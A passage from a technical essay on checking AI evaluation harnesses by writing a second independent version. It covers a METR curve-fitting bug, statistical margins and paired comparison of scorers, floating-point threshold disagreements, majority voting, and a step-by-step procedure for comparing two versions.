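Here p is the predicted chance of success on a task and S is the share of attempts that succeeded. The weight w is 1 divided by the square root of the number of tasks in the same family, which stops a large family from dominating the result. The last term, −β², is the regularization penalty. It penalizes steep slopes, so the fitted curves were flatter than the data justified. The constant C, which METR had set to 10, controls how much the data count relative to the penalty.

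A simplified example shows why this changes the time horizon. Suppose a strong model succeeds on 70% of four-hour tasks, and the curve has to pass through that point. Then:

h = 4 × (0.7 / 0.3)^(1/β) hours

With a slope of 1, the 50% time horizon is 9.3 hours. If a penalty flattens the slope to 0.8, the horizon rises to 11.5 hours, because the flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. For a weak model that succeeds on 30% of four-minute tasks, the same change shortens the horizon from 1.7 to 1.4 minutes, because its success rate at four minutes is already below 50%.

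METR found this pattern in its real results. The penalty had lengthened strong models' 50% time horizons and tended to shorten weak models', which would have made progress look somewhat faster than it was. The correction cut recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20%. The penalty had also generally shortened METR's 80% time horizons, the length of task at which it predicts a model will succeed 80% of the time. METR raised C to 100,000, which keeps the penalty in the code but makes its effect negligible.

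The January rebuild did not remove the mistake. METR describes the January estimates as using the same methodology as its first paper, with more tasks, so it must have carried over the fitting code, or at least the faulty penalty setting. It published estimates for five more models in February, before correcting the penalty in March.

The comparison of harnesses could not have exposed the penalty, because the results from both went through the same kind of fit. Claude Opus 4.5 got 289 minutes with one harness and 270 with the other, and both figures were probably too high. A partial rebuild tests only the rebuilt parts, but when the final figures match, readers can easily take that as support for the whole calculation, including the shared code.

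Comparing the corrected figures with published margins of error would not have revealed the mistake either. METR's January estimate for Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 170 to 729, so a 20% error fits easily inside the interval. But the interval reflects which tasks METR happened to choose and how each attempt turned out. Two programs that fit the same curve to the same results should agree almost exactly, so a 20% gap between them would have been a clear sign of a mistake.

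For that to work, the second programmer would have needed the exact formula. METR tried several other reasonable curves on the same data, and some of them shortened recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 35%, a larger change than the mistake had caused. Gus Hamilton, an outside analyst, had already fitted one of these alternatives to METR's published data. Even METR's intended formula can give odd results. When METR changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 even though its results had improved, because the curve no longer had to be flatter to allow for a few failures on very easy tasks.

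Some regularization might have been reasonable. METR tested a version that pulled each model's slope towards the average slope instead of towards zero. Its predictions for tasks left out of the fit improved as the pull got stronger, and the best version gave every model the same slope. If METR's specification had required only a curve relating success to task length, a second programmer could have chosen that version in good faith. A 20% gap would then have looked like a difference in method, and the misplaced penalty could have stayed in the code.

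## Noticing a disagreement and deciding which version is wrong

If a second programmer had refitted METR's curve and got time horizons 20% shorter, someone would still have had to notice the gap, rule out chance and differences in method, and work out which program was wrong. If any of these steps fails, the second version does not expose the bug.

A team can compare two versions by running both harnesses from start to finish, or by saving the model's answers from one run and giving them to both scorers. Full runs test the whole harness, but the model's answers vary from run to run. Using saved answers removes that variation but tests only the scorer and the code that runs after it.

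### Chance variation in fresh runs

In the invented example, a correct harness finds that a model complies with 10% of 500 harmful questions, and a harness with the apology rule reports 7%. Suppose instead that two correct harnesses each run the test once. If every answer has the same 10% chance of being harmful, the gap between their scores will stay within this margin about 95% of the time:

margin = 1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

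Here p is the compliance rate and n is the number of questions. The margin is about 3.7 percentage points with 500 questions and 8.3 with 100. The apology rule lowers the score by 3 points on average, so on 500 questions the measured gap would exceed the margin only about a third of the time.

Real tests have similar margins. Epoch AI ran gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond with different prompts and temperatures and got average scores from 74% to 80%. The formula gives a margin of about 8 points for the test's 198 questions, and Epoch AI's scores varied by about that much even when it repeated runs with the same settings. For HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) puts the gap needed at about 11 points.

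Published margins may also be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluation software underestimates standard errors, which measure chance variation, by 40 to 60%. If a team's standard error is half what it should be, two correct versions will differ by more than the supposed 95% margin about a third of the time.

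A fixed tolerance, such as Inspect Evals' 5% rule, does not account for the number of questions or the rate being measured. On 500 questions, the harness with the apology rule would pass a 5-point tolerance about 88% of the time. On 100 questions, the tolerance would flag that harness just over a quarter of the time, but would also flag a correct one about a fifth of the time.

A 5-point tolerance is nearly useless for rare harms. If the true rate is 1%, it accepts any result from 0% to 6%. A scorer that labels every answer safe would pass, and so would one that wrongly flags 25 harmless answers in 500. A stricter tolerance wouldn't help much with fresh runs. The correct harness would find about five harmful answers in 500. If the other found none, the difference still wouldn't be significant at the usual 5% level, because two equally good harnesses would split five harmful answers that unevenly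 about 6% of the time (2 × 0.5⁵).

### Pairing answers to the same question

The 3.7-point margin assumes that the model is equally likely to comply with every question. But a model may always comply with some questions and never with others, and those questions add no chance variation when both harnesses include them. Paired analysis accounts for this by comparing the two harnesses' results on each question before averaging. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends it for comparing two models, and it works equally well for two versions of a harness.

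Score each question 1 if the model complied and 0 if it didn't, then subtract one version's result from the other's. Abbas and colleagues give the standard error of the average difference:

standard error = standard deviation of the differences / √n

Suppose the model always complies with 25 of the 500 questions, complies half the time with another 50, and never complies with the rest. The average rate is still 10%. Two correct harnesses will disagree on about 25 questions, all from the group of 50. The standard deviation of the per-question difference is then √(25/500), or about 0.22, and the standard error of the average difference is 1 percentage point. The 95% margin falls from 3.7 points to about 2, and the gap caused by the apology rule would exceed it about four times in five.

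Comparing two versions question by question requires the result for each question, but many publications give only the total. Abbas and colleagues propose a shared database of evaluation logs so that organisations don't have to repeat each other's runs. The database would also let people who rewrite an evaluation compare their results with the original's on each question.

Running each version four times narrows the margin further, to about 1 point. Abbas and colleagues describe a rule of repeating runs until the variation between runs is small compared with the variation between questions. That makes sense for estimating a model's score, but it would stop too early when comparing two harnesses on the same questions, because pairing has already removed the variation between questions.

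A small or noisy test will miss almost any difference, so a gap inside the margin does not show that two versions agree. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a better approach, fixing "equivalence bounds" in advance. For example, a team might decide that differences of less than 1.5 points don't matter, then accept the versions as equivalent only if the whole confidence interval for the gap lies between −1.5 and +1.5. In the example, one run of each version could never meet that standard because the margin is 2 points, but four runs of each could if the measured gap was less than about half a point.

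That paper adapts a method Kaplan published in 2026, which included tests of the comparison itself. One test compared two samples from the same model, which should show no difference. Another used cases with a known difference, which the comparison should detect. A team checking a harness could compare the original with itself, then with a copy that has a planted bug.

Some faults affect only one model, so a team may need to compare its harnesses on several, but each added model is another chance for a false alarm. With ten models and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The same problem arises when comparing many models with each other. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) analyses all the language models together in one statistical model and demonstrates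 the method with six language models and 1,497 shared questions.

### Comparing stored answers

If both scorers read the same 500 stored answers, they disagree on exactly the 15 that begin with an apology and then give harmful instructions. When both scorers follow fixed rules, chance can't explain any of these disagreements, so the team needs no margin of error. Someone can read the 15 answers and see what they have in common. This method also works when the true rate of harmful answers is 1%, because the five harmful answers would be just as easy to find.

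If a scorer is a language model, it may label the same answer differently each time it runs. The team can measure this by running each scorer twice on the stored answers before comparing the two scorers. Fifteen disagreements between the scorers are much weaker evidence of a bug if one scorer's own labels differ on 12 answers between its two runs.

Stored answers can't reveal faults in anything that happened before the model answered. Some of those faults are large. Epoch AI reports that the AI company MiniMax found a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, between its own interface to its model and a standard one. Two scorers reading the answers from either interface could agree perfectly. Each part of a harness therefore needs a different comparison:

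| Part of the harness | What to compare | Should the results match? |
|---|---|---|
| Task data | The questions and answer keys that each version loads | Exactly |
| Prompts and settings | The requests that each version sends to a dummy model | Exactly, where the specification gives the wording |
| Tools and agent loop | What happens when a scripted agent runs the same commands | Exactly, apart from details such as the time |
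| Connection to the model | Repeated fresh runs, if possible through different providers | Only within chance variation |
| Scorer | Labels for the same stored answers | Exactly for fixed rules, less closely for a language model |
| Aggregation | The final figure from the same labels | Apart from rounding |

### When two correct versions disagree

Even an exact comparison can produce a disagreement when neither version has a bug. *The Consistent Comparison Problem in N-Version Software* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1989) describes one way this happens. Computers store most decimal numbers approximately, so two correct programs can calculate slightly different values for the same quantity. If the specification requires comparing that quantity with a threshold, the values can fall on opposite sides of it.

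For example, suppose a scorer adds two ratings and labels an answer harmful if the total is greater than 0.3. One answer gets ratings of 0.1 and 0.2. In the number format that most programs use, 0.1 + 0.2 comes to 0.30000000000000004, so the scorer labels the answer harmful. A second scorer stores the ratings as whole tenths, gets exactly 3, and labels it safe.

Rounding the totals to two decimal places would fix this case but create disagreements in others. For example, totals of 0.3049999 and 0.3050001 would round to 0.30 and 0.31.

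A tiny difference can also have large effects later in the program. Suppose a harness stops an agent once it has spent $5. If one version calculates the cost as $4.9999999 and another as $5, only the first gives the agent another turn, in which it might solve the task. Titolo, Moscato and Muñoz (2020) call this kind of divergence "test instability" and describe tools for generating programs that provably deal with it.

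The problem also affects the evidence about shared mistakes. *Verifying Launch Interceptor Routines With the Asymptotic Method* (1994), a report from the American research company ORA, examines a student program written to the specification that Knight and Leveson had used. One launch condition asks how far a point lies from the line through two others. If those two points coincide, the program must use the distance to the shared point instead. Suppose that distance is 10. If the two points are almost but not quite identical, the direction of the line depends on the tiny gap between them, so the answer can be anything from 0 to 10, and a rounding error could change it completely.

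Knight and Leveson counted every disagreement with the reference program as a failure. ORA objected that this could mark valid programs as faulty. If the reference used one reasonable formula and several students used another, the students' programs would appear to share a fault. ORA also questioned whether comparing the cosines of angles was a fault, since a program has to calculate a cosine to find the angle.

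ORA did not rerun the original 27 programs, so its report doesn't show how many of the 1,255 coincident failures were borderline cases. The cosine fault accounts for very few, because it made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson had also traced the failures to the code, which is what ORA recommended, and found real logical errors. ORA found a logical error unrelated to rounding in the student program. Ron and colleagues found the same error, which involves circles, in many AI-written programs three decades later.

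ORA suggested a way to separate borderline cases from faults. Testers run the reference program several times, with small random changes to the numbers just before each comparison, and accept any result that matches one of those runs. A team could similarly vary a scorer's cutoff. If moving the cutoff from 0.50 to 0.51 removes a disagreement, the answer was probably borderline.

This test can miss a real bug when scores take only a few values. Suppose a judge rates answers from 1 to 5, and the specification counts a 3 as harmful. A programmer who writes "greater than 3" instead of "3 or more" will mislabel every answer that gets a 3, possibly dozens of them. A small change to the cutoff would make those disagreements disappear too, so someone should check the specification before dismissing them.

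### Deciding which version is wrong

The Airbus A310's flap controls could disconnect when two programs disagreed, without anyone having to know which was right. But an evaluation team has to publish a number, so it needs a way to determine the correct answer in the disputed cases.

Adding a third version and taking the majority label doesn't reliably show which version is wrong. McAllister, Sun and Vouk (1987) emphasise in *Reliability of Voting in Fault-Tolerant Software Systems for Small Output Spaces* that agreement is different from correctness. With only two possible labels, at least two of three scorers must always agree, whether or not they are right.

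Suppose three scorers each mislabel 10% of answers, and their errors are independent. When one disagrees with the other two, the chance that the majority is right is:

(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 90%

Now suppose two of the scorers share a list of refusal phrases and are wrong together on 5% of answers. Both are then right on 85%. When the third scorer disagrees with them, the chance that the majority is right falls to:

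(0.85 × 0.1) / (0.85 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) ≈ 65%

For most scorers, the best way to decide which version is wrong is to have a person check the answers against the specification without knowing which version produced which label. Reading 15 answers takes a few minutes. The person should also see some answers on which the scorers agree, because a fault they share won't cause a disagreement.

Changing the input slightly can help locate the cause. In an appendix to the 1987 NASA report, Paul Ammann and Knight tried a similar method for keeping faulty programs running. They moved each radar point a tiny distance and ran the same program again. With some faults the program usually worked the second time, and with others it usually failed again. The team could delete the apology from each disputed answer, leave the instructions unchanged, and run both scorers again. If one scorer changes its label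 and the other doesn't, the first is relying on the apology, which the specification doesn't mention.

Sometimes the specification doesn't determine which version is right. Suppose the model refuses 12 requests but then gives half the steps needed to carry them out. One scorer counts these as harmful and the other doesn't, so they report 62 and 50 harmful answers in 500, or 12.4% and 10%. Neither programmer has made a mistake. The disagreement shows that the evaluation's result depends on a choice that nobody wrote down.

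The team can report both figures, or choose one reading and add it to the specification. Whoever chooses should not know which reading makes the model look safer. ORA recommends writing the uncertainty about borderline numbers into the specification, so that the code must return true if a value is clearly above the limit and false if it is clearly below, but may return either if the value is too close to tell. A safety evaluation could send these close cases to a human reader.

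### How a second version loses its independence

The person writing the second version can copy a mistake from the first without meaning to. *A Second Generation Experiment in Fault-Tolerant Software* (Knight, 1986) includes a draft plan for the NASA experiment with twenty programs. Knight and his co-author John Kelly thought the choice of programming method mattered little, provided it resembled industry practice. They considered the rules for running the project crucial, because the whole experiment would be wasted if they couldn't guarantee that the teams had worked independently.

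Reading the original code is the most obvious way to lose independence, but asking questions can also compromise it. The second author will probably find gaps in the specification and ask the original authors what they meant, and they may answer by describing what their code does. An email-only rule like the one in the launch experiment reduces this risk. But Knight and Leveson note that some of their programmers were 3,000 miles apart and had never heard of each other, and they still made related errors.

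Two versions can also share a library, an answer key, a model provider or the language model that judges the answers. Replacing all the shared parts would often be impractical, so a team can list them and say that the comparison didn't test them.

Comparing versions layer by layer limits how they can be written, because both programs must produce intermediate results in the same form. In UCLA's flight-control experiment, the researchers chose certain intermediate values to compare, and they reported that this restricted how the programmers could design their programs. One disagreement arose because a program used an extra internal variable that the comparison points didn't cover, and the researchers then proposed a rule against such variables. An evaluation team can avoid most of these problems by comparing only at natural boundaries, such as the request sent to the model and the label given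 to each answer.

The second version can also lose its independence after it is finished. Epoch AI says that people who run benchmarks through outside providers have to experiment a lot to reproduce known scores. This is a sensible way to find a faulty provider but a poor way to check the original score, because the experiments stop when the numbers match.

Suppose the published figure is 7%, and a correct new harness has a true average of 10%. The author keeps changing settings that don't affect this average and rerunning the test until a result is within 1 point of the published figure. If each answer has an independent 10% chance of being harmful, a single run has about an 8% chance of matching this closely. Over ten runs, the chance of at least one match is more than half. The author might then keep the setting that produced the match and report that the new harness confirms the old one.

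A change that systematically lowers the score would make the two versions' scores match sooner. If the author adds a rule that treats apologies as refusals, the score falls to about 7%, but the previously correct version now contains the original bug.

### A procedure for comparing two versions

The following steps limit these problems:

1. Before writing any code, the team decides how large a difference would matter for the safety claim. It also lists every component that the two versions will share.
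2. The second author works from the specification, without access to the original code or its published scores. Someone else answers questions in writing and adds each answer to the specification.
3. The second author tests the new version in the ordinary way, including with known-answer controls. The team then freezes it by saving a copy that nobody may change before the comparison.
4. The team compares the two versions one layer at a time. It starts with the task data, prompts and settings, then runs both scorers on stored answers and both aggregation programs on the same labels. Fresh runs come last, because they cost the most and are the hardest to interpret.
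5. Someone logs every difference before anyone fixes it, including the input, both outputs and the suspected cause.
6. A reader who doesn't know which version is which judges the disputed answers, along with a sample of those on which the versions agree.
7. The team changes a version only when the specification or other evidence shows that it is wrong. A mismatch with the other score is not enough. The final report gives the results of the frozen comparison as well as the corrected ones.

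Nobody has measured what this procedure would cost for a safety evaluation or how many errors it would catch at that cost. The older research doesn't answer these questions either. Knight reports that the NASA experiment was originally meant to compare multi-version software with a single version that cost the same to develop. The researchers dropped that goal because they couldn't afford enough programs for a fair test.

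Susan Brilliant and Knight expected a second version to save more work in testing than it took to write, because nobody would have to work out the correct outputs by hand. That is plausible for a program that needs a million tests. But a person who spends a minute on each of 500 short answers can label them all in a little over eight hours. This may take less time than writing and debugging a second scorer, and it gives the team a label to check the scorer against for every answer, including those that two scorers would both get wrong.

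Hand labelling is much less practical for agents, whose transcripts can run to hundreds of messages. It also doesn't help with aggregation code, which is probably the easiest part to write twice because the formula is short and the comparison needs no new runs of the model. By contrast, comparing two harnesses with four runs each on 500 questions requires 4,000 answers from the model, and an agent may need hours for each one.
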